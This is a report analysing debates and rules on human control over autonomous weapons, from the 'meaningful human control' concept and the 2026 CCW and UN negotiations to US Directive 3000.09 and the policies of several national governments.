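Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on UK policy. The group is named after the article of Additional Protocol I that requires states to review new weapons. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 wanted to know what that meant. It called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. It chose the word "meaningful" to exclude cases where a person presses a button whenever a computer prompts them to, without knowing what the weapon will hit.

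The phrase "individual attacks" is also open to interpretation. If a drone patrols for ten minutes and fires at three aircraft, a campaigner may count three attacks and expect human control over each, while a commander may count the whole patrol as one attack, which the pilot's original order already covers.

Critics call the phrase "meaningful human control" vague because it does not specify who must have control, how much, or at what point before a missile is launched. Two governments could both promise it while one requires a pilot to check every target and the other requires only that a commander send out the drones.

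Supporters reply that the law of armed conflict already depends on terms like this. Attackers must take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" civilian harm, and no treaty puts a number on either. A more exact rule could also work worse. If a treaty required ten seconds for every approval, an air force could comply without giving its operators time to ask a controller about the target, since the full check in the earlier time budget took 30 seconds.

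The reply is a good answer to the claim that a vague rule is no rule, but it gives less reason to expect that states would apply the rule in the same way. Domestic courts have given "reasonable care" a fairly settled meaning over thousands of cases, but international courts rarely judge individual air attacks, and air forces keep much of the evidence secret.

### Responding to reasons

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to make the idea more exact in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. For a system made up of people and machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions:

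1. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
2. At least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do, and must also understand that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

They call the first condition tracking, which has nothing to do with radar tracks, and the second tracing.

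One way to test the first condition is to change one morally relevant fact and check whether the outcome changes. If the system fires whether the contact is a fighter or an airliner, it does not respond to the reason against killing passengers. On its own, a policy trained in B-ACE fails this test because its observations represent every detected opponent as an enemy. The policy could still be part of a system that passes if a classifier, a controller or a pilot supplies the missing information and can block the shot.

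On this account, a human decision to fire isn't enough for control. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 decided to fire, but they could see nothing that distinguished the friendly jet from a missile, so the fact that it was friendly could not affect their choice. The account also doesn't always require a human to approve each shot, as long as the system as a whole responds to the right reasons.

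The second condition concerns what one person knows. Suppose the engineers know that a classifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless aircraft, but not where it will be used. The pilot knows that an air route crosses the patrol area, but has never seen the error rate. They could foresee an attack on an airliner only by combining what they know. The air force would have to tell the pilot the error rate, and update it whenever engineers retrained the classifier. The international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots makes a similar demand in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), which calls users' functional understanding of a weapon a key component of meaningful human control.

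This condition partly answers Sparrow's worry that nobody would be responsible for an autonomous weapon's choices, since it rules out using the weapon unless a suitable person exists. That person may still not deserve blame for a mistake that nobody could have foreseen.

The account doesn't settle whose reasons count when they conflict, as when a commander wants to stop a bomber and an airliner is flying close behind it. It also gives no threshold for how reliably the system must respond. A classifier that correctly clears 98 airliners out of 100 usually responds to the difference between airliners and fighters, but someone still has to decide whether that is good enough.

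### An approved area for ten minutes

The two conditions give a more definite answer when applied to a pilot who approves attacks on anything that software labels hostile in an area during the next ten minutes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an airliner enters the area every five minutes and the classifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of them. Two airliners arrive during the approval, and the chance that the drone selects at least one is

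1 − 0.98² ≈ 4 per cent.

Over 20 such approvals, the chance rises to about 55 per cent.

A two-minute limit would cut the risk of each approval to about 0.8 per cent. But over a ten-minute patrol, the pilot would have to renew the approval four times, and the same two airliners would still arrive. The shorter limit would make the patrol safer only if the pilot checked the airspace again before each renewal.

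A time limit also doesn't make the drone respond to new events, so it shortens a failure of control without preventing it. If the two sides agree to a ceasefire after four minutes, a pilot with a working link can cancel the approval. If the link has failed, the drone may go on attacking for another six minutes, until the approval expires, because the enemy aircraft look the same to its sensors as before.

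The second condition depends mostly on the pilot, who would have to know about the air route, the classifier's errors and what the drone does when it loses its link. Both conditions might be met even though software picks every target, if a well-informed pilot approves a small area of empty sea and can cancel the approval at any time. They might both fail when a pilot approves each target separately but has only five seconds to decide and no independent information.

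People who think a human must choose each person to be killed will see that result as a defect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions concern responsiveness and responsibility, so they don't address the argument that a machine's choice wrongs the victim even when the attack is lawful and accurate.

### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for part of this treaty. The ban on targeting people would cover any weapon "the target profile of which otherwise represents one or more persons". The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers.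 It also warns that police might use them and that armed groups might acquire or misuse them.

Other autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, which are military whatever they are doing. A civilian bus that carries soldiers is a military objective only because of its use, and it may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes.

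The ICRC's examples don't include fighter aircraft, but fighters clearly belong with the tanks and warships it does list. Those also have crews, so the ICRC evidently doesn't count a weapon as targeting people merely because people are inside the target. Most air-to-air systems would then fall into the restricted group.

| What the autonomous weapon attacks | Likely result under the ICRC's proposals |
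|---|---|
| Enemy fighters, crewed or uncrewed | Allowed within limits, if its effects are predictable enough |
| An airliner that the enemy is using to carry troops | Prohibited, because the airliner is military only by use |
| Any aircraft that enters an area | Prohibited, because the targets include civilian aircraft |
| A pilot descending by parachute | Prohibited, because the target is a person |

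Restricting the kind of target doesn't prevent mistaken identity. The crew of the Vincennes believed they were firing at an F-14, which is a military objective by nature.

It is harder to say when an air-to-air system would be too unpredictable. A draft that the ICRC defended in August 2026 prohibited using autonomous weapons "where their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Limits on area and ammunition can contain the effects of a learned policy even if nobody can fully predict its behavior. A drone might therefore pass this test if confined to a closed stretch of sea but fail it near an air route.

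A separate paragraph of the draft also required the weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. This would have been much harder for a policy trained by reinforcement learning to meet, because limits on area and ammunition do not explain why a neural network chose to fire.

Stop Killer Robots has a similar list of prohibitions, but it would ban weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, rather than unpredictable ones. According to Anews, a Turkish news outlet, it also wants to ban weapons that target people and to restrict the rest. A predictable weapon may still not be under meaningful control. For example, a drone might reliably attack every aircraft that doesn't send a friendly transponder reply, but nobody could call it off if its link failed.

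In a paper urging states to act early, the ICRC (2026) points out that a CCW protocol banned blinding laser weapons before their use became widespread. This precedent shows that states can ban a weapon in advance, but autonomy is harder to isolate than a laser built only to blind people. A drone that waits for approval to fire may differ from one that doesn't by a single software setting.

### From "meaningful" to "control and human judgment"

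The CCW parties asked a group of governmental experts to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. By December 2025, its working draft, the *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

That phrase allows the amount of control to vary with the circumstances, but it doesn't specify when people have to exercise it. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records that the chair asked states whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". A pilot who approves an area exercises this kind of indirect control.

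The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The dates differ because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past midnight without changing its official date.

Delegates discussed the result the following week at a preparatory meeting. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an unofficial, automatic transcript of that meeting and may contain small wording errors. In the transcript, Brazil and the United States both describe the agreed principle as "control and human judgment", which the report treats as necessary for complying with the law of armed conflict. Italy added that people may exercise these "directly or indirectly",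 so the text appears to allow area approvals.

The word order had been disputed. Three days before the adoption, in a statement titled *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The phrase that delegates quoted afterwards attaches it only to "judgment", so a government could argue that software such as a run-time monitor may supply the control. Human Rights Watch doesn't read the report that way, and its summary refers to "human control and judgment".

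Turkey also tried to narrow the meaning. Its delegate said before the adoption that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control of a weapon, according to the United Nations transcript of the experts' closing session. If other states accept that reading, the phrase would mainly restate duties that attackers already have.

The draft was more specific about what control involves. It called for a responsible chain of command and for limits on the type of target and on the time, area, scale and number of engagements. Under the draft, only a human could change the weapon's target and mission parameters, and someone had to be able to deactivate it. The final report keeps some practical measures, but France listed limits on a system changing its own mission parameters among the points still missing. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human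 judgment and control in practice.

Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The final version drops the references to ethics, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Brazil complained that the report also fails to recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

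One related requirement remained. The chair told the preparatory meeting that people must be able to understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. A learned policy can meet this requirement more easily than a demand for explainability, because testers can measure how often an agent fires at the wrong aircraft without being able to explain its network's weights. They still need to test it in settings like those where it will fly.

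### How the experts define the weapons

The definition in the experts' report, which diplomats call a characterisation, depends on what a weapon can do. The chair explained in the closing session that a weapon's designed purpose and primary function don't matter. A drone that could select its own targets but has been instructed not to would therefore meet the definition, although it might count as semi-autonomous under US Directive 3000.09.

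The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the weapon decides which objects in it to attack, the definition still covers the weapon. It would therefore cover the drone with a ten-minute area approval.

This explanation comes from the chair's statement, not the definition itself, so a later group could dispute it. Colombia asked for the statement to form part of the basis for future work. The definition only determines which weapons the proposed prohibitions and restrictions would cover, and falling within it doesn't make a weapon unlawful.

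### What the states want

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons with artificial intelligence and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for new preventive restrictions or prohibitions. It agreed that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose the "specific forms and methods" of control. That would preserve the ambiguity that critics of "meaningful human control" complain about, because two air forces could use very different procedures and both claim to meet the standard.

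The United States praised the agreed definition and the passages on control and human judgment. It asked for more time to work out how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons, probably under a multiyear mandate with more meetings each year. It also suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about their practices. It neither accepted nor rejected a treaty in its statement, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) names the United States and Russia among the big arms producers whose opposition weakened the eventual agreement.

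In a much shorter statement, China supported the "continuous development of rules" for new technologies within the CCW and a next mandate that all parties could accept. It didn't commit to a treaty or rule one out.

Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa were among the states that wanted to start negotiations. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not settle what the experts had failed to settle in their final week. Brazil called for a legally binding protocol and rejected a simple extension of the old mandate. Mexico regretted that the report did not define human judgment and control more clearly, and saw the gaps as matters to negotiate.

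Singapore raised the main practical objection to moving quickly. It shares the hope for binding rules, but argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons did not join. The supporters' best answer is that waiting is also risky, because armed forces may come to depend on the weapons while the talks continue. Neither side can show how a treaty would change the behaviour of states that refuse to join. South Africa wanted negotiations but shared part of Singapore's concern, and warned against moving the talks outside the CCW.

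### A vote in New York and a compromise in Geneva

The UN General Assembly has also taken up the subject. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, decides by majority, so a few opponents can't block a resolution as they can in the CCW. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states.

| First Committee vote | States in favour | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | Views from states and others, for a UN report |
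| November 2025 | 156 | Completion of the experts' elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| October 2026 | 163 | Negotiation of an instrument |

CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* gives the first count and records that Russia voted against the resolution and China abstained. The second count is from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots both give 163 for 2026. The number of supporters has barely changed since 2023, although the resolutions have become more demanding.

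A state can support an "instrument" without supporting a binding treaty. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Of these, 70 were among the 128 parties to the CCW, a majority but far from consensus. In November, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 supporters of a treaty.

The CCW's Review Conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Before it opened, Human Rights Watch and two other campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other states formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

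The conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November, with a compromise. The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and in 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference president, Julien Thöni, explained that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS, the parties agreed on "develop" instead. Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also used the word "elaborate" to describe the task.

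The choice of verb may make little difference to the experts' daily work, since they will have to agree on a text either way, but it matters more for what the parties have committed to. A mandate to negotiate a treaty would have settled the aim in advance, while this one lets any party resist a binding result in 2028.

Anews reports that Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument is still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots criticised a "watered-down mandate" and objected that many of the discussions had excluded observers and civil society.

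If the experts fail to agree, supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, and Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly. In the 1990s, states negotiated a ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW. More than 160 states have joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

An agreement on autonomous weapons might not bind some of the countries developing them for air combat. The United States, Turkey and Australia have fired radar-guided missiles from uncrewed jets in tests. According to news reports from Geneva, the United States opposes binding rules, and Turkey told the experts that their work should not lead to a binding instrument. If the United States and Turkey did not join a treaty, their aircraft would be subject to existing law and any limits their governments chose.

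## National military rules on autonomous engagement

No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force, so the limits on when a drone may fire come from the law of armed conflict and from each country's own rules, some of which are more binding than others. A pilot can face a court martial for breaking the rules of engagement, but a defence ministry can go back on a press statement without breaking any rule. The practical question for each country is whether a drone could fire at an aircraft without a human approving that shot.

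### What binds the US armed forces

Congress passes laws, the President instructs departments, and the Department of Defense issues directives that all its organisations must follow. Within those limits, commanders issue rules of engagement for particular operations and usually keep them secret. Doctrine describes how forces should normally operate, but commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances.

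| Document or statement | Type | Could it stop a drone from firing? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Orders | Yes, directly |
| Directive 3000.09 | Department policy | Yes, by keeping a weapon out of service |
| Defence acts for 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Law | No, their provisions on the directive only require reports to Congress |
| Presidential memorandum of June 2026 | Instruction to departments | No, but it orders a new version of the directive |
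| Targeting doctrine of April 2026 | Guidance | Only through commanders who follow it |
| Responsible AI memo of 2021 | Guidance | No |
| Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 | Proposal | Only if it becomes law |
| Air Force promise that its drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" | Public statement | No |

The 2021 memo set out six tenets for building military AI, including real-time monitoring, but it isn't binding, and officials may follow it unevenly. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), congressional auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.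 The director of the audit pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, "not a department instruction".

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 binds the U.S. Department of Defense. Its central standard is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard appeared in the first version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), and remains in the 2023 version.

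The standard requires that a weapon be designed to allow human judgment, but its wording does not require a person to judge each shot. The judgment can come from a commander who never sees the target. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to take appropriate care and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons and that human judgment does not mean manual control, two points that are often misread. According to a separate Congressional Research Service note (2026), a human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously".

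Suppose a commander confirms that a stretch of sea is closed to civilian traffic and that no friendly aircraft will cross it, then sends two drones there for ten minutes to attack any hostile aircraft. On this reading, that decision could satisfy the standard even though nobody approves each shot. The same order near an air route would presumably call for more human judgment, but the directive gives no way to determine how much. It also sets no limit on how long before a shot the judgment may come, or on how many drones one operator may supervise.

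The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that neither version makes clear what an appropriate level is. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government had already answered this kind of criticism by arguing that the right level differs between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

A rule that lets the required level of human judgment vary with the circumstances can cover both a ship's crew facing twenty missiles, who can't assess each one, and a pilot overseeing one drone 80 km from its target, who usually has time to assess it. But this flexibility also makes a breach hard to prove, because a commander accused of using too little judgment can reply that the level was appropriate in the circumstances.

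Other parts of the directive are more demanding. The Department of Defense wants the technology in these weapons to be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain it. That requirement will be hard to meet with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The UN experts dropped a similar requirement from their final report.

The directive also calls for minimising failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It gives no number for an acceptable level, but engineers may have figures to work to, because the under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

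### Who approves an autonomous weapon

In the United States, an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

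Before development, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that there is a plan for testing, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they need results from realistic tests, a completed legal review, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

These reviews don't cover early research. Formal development begins only after a preliminary design review or, in major programmes, at a set milestone. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use, and the definition excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A research team could therefore build a prototype that selects its own targets and test it on a range before either approval, although the directive's other rules and ordinary range safety rules would still apply.

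It is hard to tell when the approval of a learned policy stops being valid. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the old approval no longer covers them. If engineers retrain a target classifier after every flight, each version may differ only slightly from the last, but the fiftieth may differ greatly from the one officials approved. The directive requires tests after changes to confirm that safety features still work, but it doesn't define a substantial difference between two neural networks.

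Outsiders can't easily check whether a weapon has been through this review. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. The lack of a public statement about a combat drone therefore doesn't show whether it passed, failed or didn't need the review.

### Weapons exempt from senior review

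Four groups of weapons don't need these approvals. The first is semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, such as a drone that fires only at aircraft a human has selected. The second and third are weapons that choose their own targets in defence, provided that an operator supervises them and they attack "materiel" (equipment). The fourth is weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, for example by jamming a radar.

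One of these defensive exemptions covers the defence of staffed bases and crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft. It applies only to local defence against attacks that leave very little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. A drone that shoots down a missile heading for the crewed fighter it escorts would probably qualify.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is worded more broadly, with no requirement that the defence be local or that the attack be urgent or overwhelming. Read literally, the directive exempts a supervised drone from senior review more readily when it protects another drone than when it protects a pilot. This reverses the priorities in the earlier examples, where saving a drone barely lowered the certainty needed to fire and saving a crewed aircraft lowered it more. The drafters may have assumed that protecting drones would be a minor task.

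| What the drone is designed to do | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Fire at a track that a pilot selected, at a moment the software chooses | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Intercept missiles aimed at a crewed fighter, under supervision | Probably not |
| Fire at aircraft attacking another drone, under supervision | Probably not |
| Attack any hostile aircraft in an area, under supervision | Yes |
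| Do the same without supervision | Yes |

It is less clear whether a crewed enemy fighter counts as equipment, or "materiel", a term the Department of Defense leaves to a separate military dictionary to define. An aircraft is equipment in the ordinary military sense, but destroying it will often kill the crew. If crewed aircraft count, a supervised drone could shoot one down in defence without the three officials having reviewed the weapon.

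The exemptions remove only the extra approval by senior officials. An exempt weapon still needs testing and a legal review, and it must allow appropriate human judgment.

The defensive exemptions also depend on supervision, which a drone can lose when an enemy jams its link. The 2012 version had an explicit rule that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft could not, after losing contact, select and attack targets that an operator had not already chosen. The 2023 version omits this rule. The omission may matter little for semi-autonomous weapons, because the definition still limits them to targets that an operator has selected. But the old rule would have given engineers a clear design requirement for a lost link, and neither version had one for supervised weapons that choose their own targets.

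### Waivers and reports to Congress

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The standard of human judgment and the law of war still apply, but the armed forces could field a drone that selects its own targets without the evidence the three officials would otherwise demand. An urgent need is most likely to arise in a war, when the pressure to skip tests is greatest.

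The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and state how long it is expected to last. The requirement also applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09.

Congress is notified only after the Pentagon waives the review, and has no veto under this law. The Pentagon could waive the review, field the drone the next day and tell the committees four weeks after that. Part of the notice may be secret. Other laws require a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, and notice within 30 days of any change to the directive.

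In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for 2027 that would write the review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it on its own (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Most of the bill's provisions on autonomous weapons follow the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

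The committee's text also makes "appropriate" more specific. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of how they selected their targets, which would help investigators after a mistaken shot. These requirements would be hard to reconcile with a drone that keeps choosing targets after its link fails, because nobody could then supervise it or intervene.

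The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy, so it attempts to regulate these weapons rather than prevent them. The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. Liang considers the Senate text's passage uncertain, and it is not binding until the two chambers agree.

### The presidential memorandum and the overdue directive

As far as news reports show, the update ordered in the June memorandum is overdue, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. However, the department would have to tell only the congressional committees about a change.

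The memorandum itself sets no rule on who may fire. The White House wants military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. That definition doesn't require a human to act before a missile is fired. An air force could claim to meet it by recording a mistaken shot and retraining the policy the next day.

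Under the memorandum, commanders "remain responsible and accountable" for the obligations in the same paragraph, which concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. That paragraph does not cover a machine's shots, and commanders' responsibility for an unlawful attack comes from other law. The phrase "human oversight" appears only in a complaint that competitors have too little regard for it. A classified annex was due within 90 days, so the public text may be incomplete.

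Under the memorandum, contracts or other means must ensure that no company can prevent the armed forces from using an AI system they depend on. A company that wrote a drone's software would violate this policy if it kept a remote switch that blocked autonomous firing.

Liang reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy under which suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The AI company Anthropic then refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Suppliers can limit by contract how the armed forces use their products, but the government is now trying to remove such limits.

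### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved the revised targeting doctrine without announcing it and has not published it, so the public evidence is the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried. The doctrine foresees a shift from today's systems, in which a human initiates actions, to ones in which AI initiates them under human monitoring. It also warns that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

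These passages come from a new chapter on the future of targeting. They describe what may happen and don't authorise anyone to use such a weapon today. A commander who wanted a drone to select its own targets would still need both a weapon that complies with Directive 3000.09 and rules of engagement that permit its use.

The doctrine also warns forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war, whatever automated tools they use.

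A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This can be consistent with the doctrine on present practice, since the doctrine also places humans in the loop today. They differ about the future, because "always" rules out the completely autonomous systems that the doctrine says may become necessary.

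The reply is stricter than the department's binding policy, because the directive's standard does not require a human in the loop, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The official did not define "critical operational decisions", so the phrase might cover the order to patrol but not the choice of targets.

The claim about present practice can be accurate only if older systems such as Patriot and Aegis don't count as AI, or if crews no longer use their automatic modes. Both air defence systems have modes in which they can engage targets automatically, and the Patriot did so by mistake in 2003. The claim was also made in a reply to a journalist, which does not bind later commanders.

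### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous weapons. Its purpose, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, is to build autonomous and robotic systems and provide them to the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes the approved mission, which concerns producing and sustaining affordable uncrewed systems. The command is to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027.

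None of these accounts describes any new authority to fire for the command or the software it buys. The command was still a concept in October, and its planning office deals with strategy, money and procurement, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

If it becomes a combatant command, its commander will have to use autonomous weapons in line with their approvals under the current directive, and may not modify them to operate outside the exemptions without new approval. The command could still affect firing indirectly by deciding which drones to buy and test. If most of those drones could work only with area approvals, operators would have little chance to approve individual shots, whatever the directive allowed.

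The Senate committee's bill would create a similar command with authority over operational tests, according to the National Law Review. An organisation that exists to spread autonomous weapons would therefore help judge whether they work. The bill partly offsets this by having the Pentagon's separate testing office check autonomous weapons, but Liang notes that the Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

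### Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and China

By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed a US-led political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The declaration, which the Congressional Research Service dates to 2023, isn't legally binding. The positions of individual governments described here are from 2021 and 2022, and later rules may have replaced them.

Britain's defence ministry said in 2022 that people must be appropriately involved in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It said they could do this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits on it beforehand. Under that policy, a British drone could fire at an aircraft without anyone approving the shot, as long as someone had set suitable limits. Britain had earlier promised to keep weapons under human control, and the policy is consistent with that promise only if setting limits counts as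 control.

In 2021, an ethics committee that advises France's armed forces minister recommended that the country renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons. It accepted weapons with some autonomy, even in engaging targets, if commanders keep control of how they are used. A French drone might therefore be allowed to fire at an aircraft without separate approval, but the committee only gives advice, and whether a particular drone could do so would depend on its orders.

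The German coalition that took office in 2021 rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely outside human control. This was a political commitment by a government that left office in 2025. The wording also didn't clearly exclude a drone that chooses its own targets while a supervisor can stop it.

Germany, France and Spain started the Future Combat Air System to develop a crewed fighter accompanied by drones. The manufacturer Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up a forum to discuss the project's ethics. Such a forum can influence the design, for example by asking what evidence the display gives a pilot who must confirm a target. It can't order a pilot to hold fire, and its advice would become binding only if governments wrote it into requirements or orders.

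For Sweden, the published accounts of the Gripen E trials describe agents that flew the aircraft, but not who would authorise a missile launch. They don't show what the Swedish Air Force would allow a drone to do. The Gripen also has a pilot on board, so permission for an agent to fly it would not imply permission for an uncrewed aircraft to fire.

China told the other CCW states in 2022 that an unacceptable autonomous weapon has several features, including no human intervention at any stage and no way to stop it once it has started. A drone that selected its own targets but obeyed a command to stop would probably not fit that description. This negotiating position doesn't show what the Chinese air force's own orders allow.
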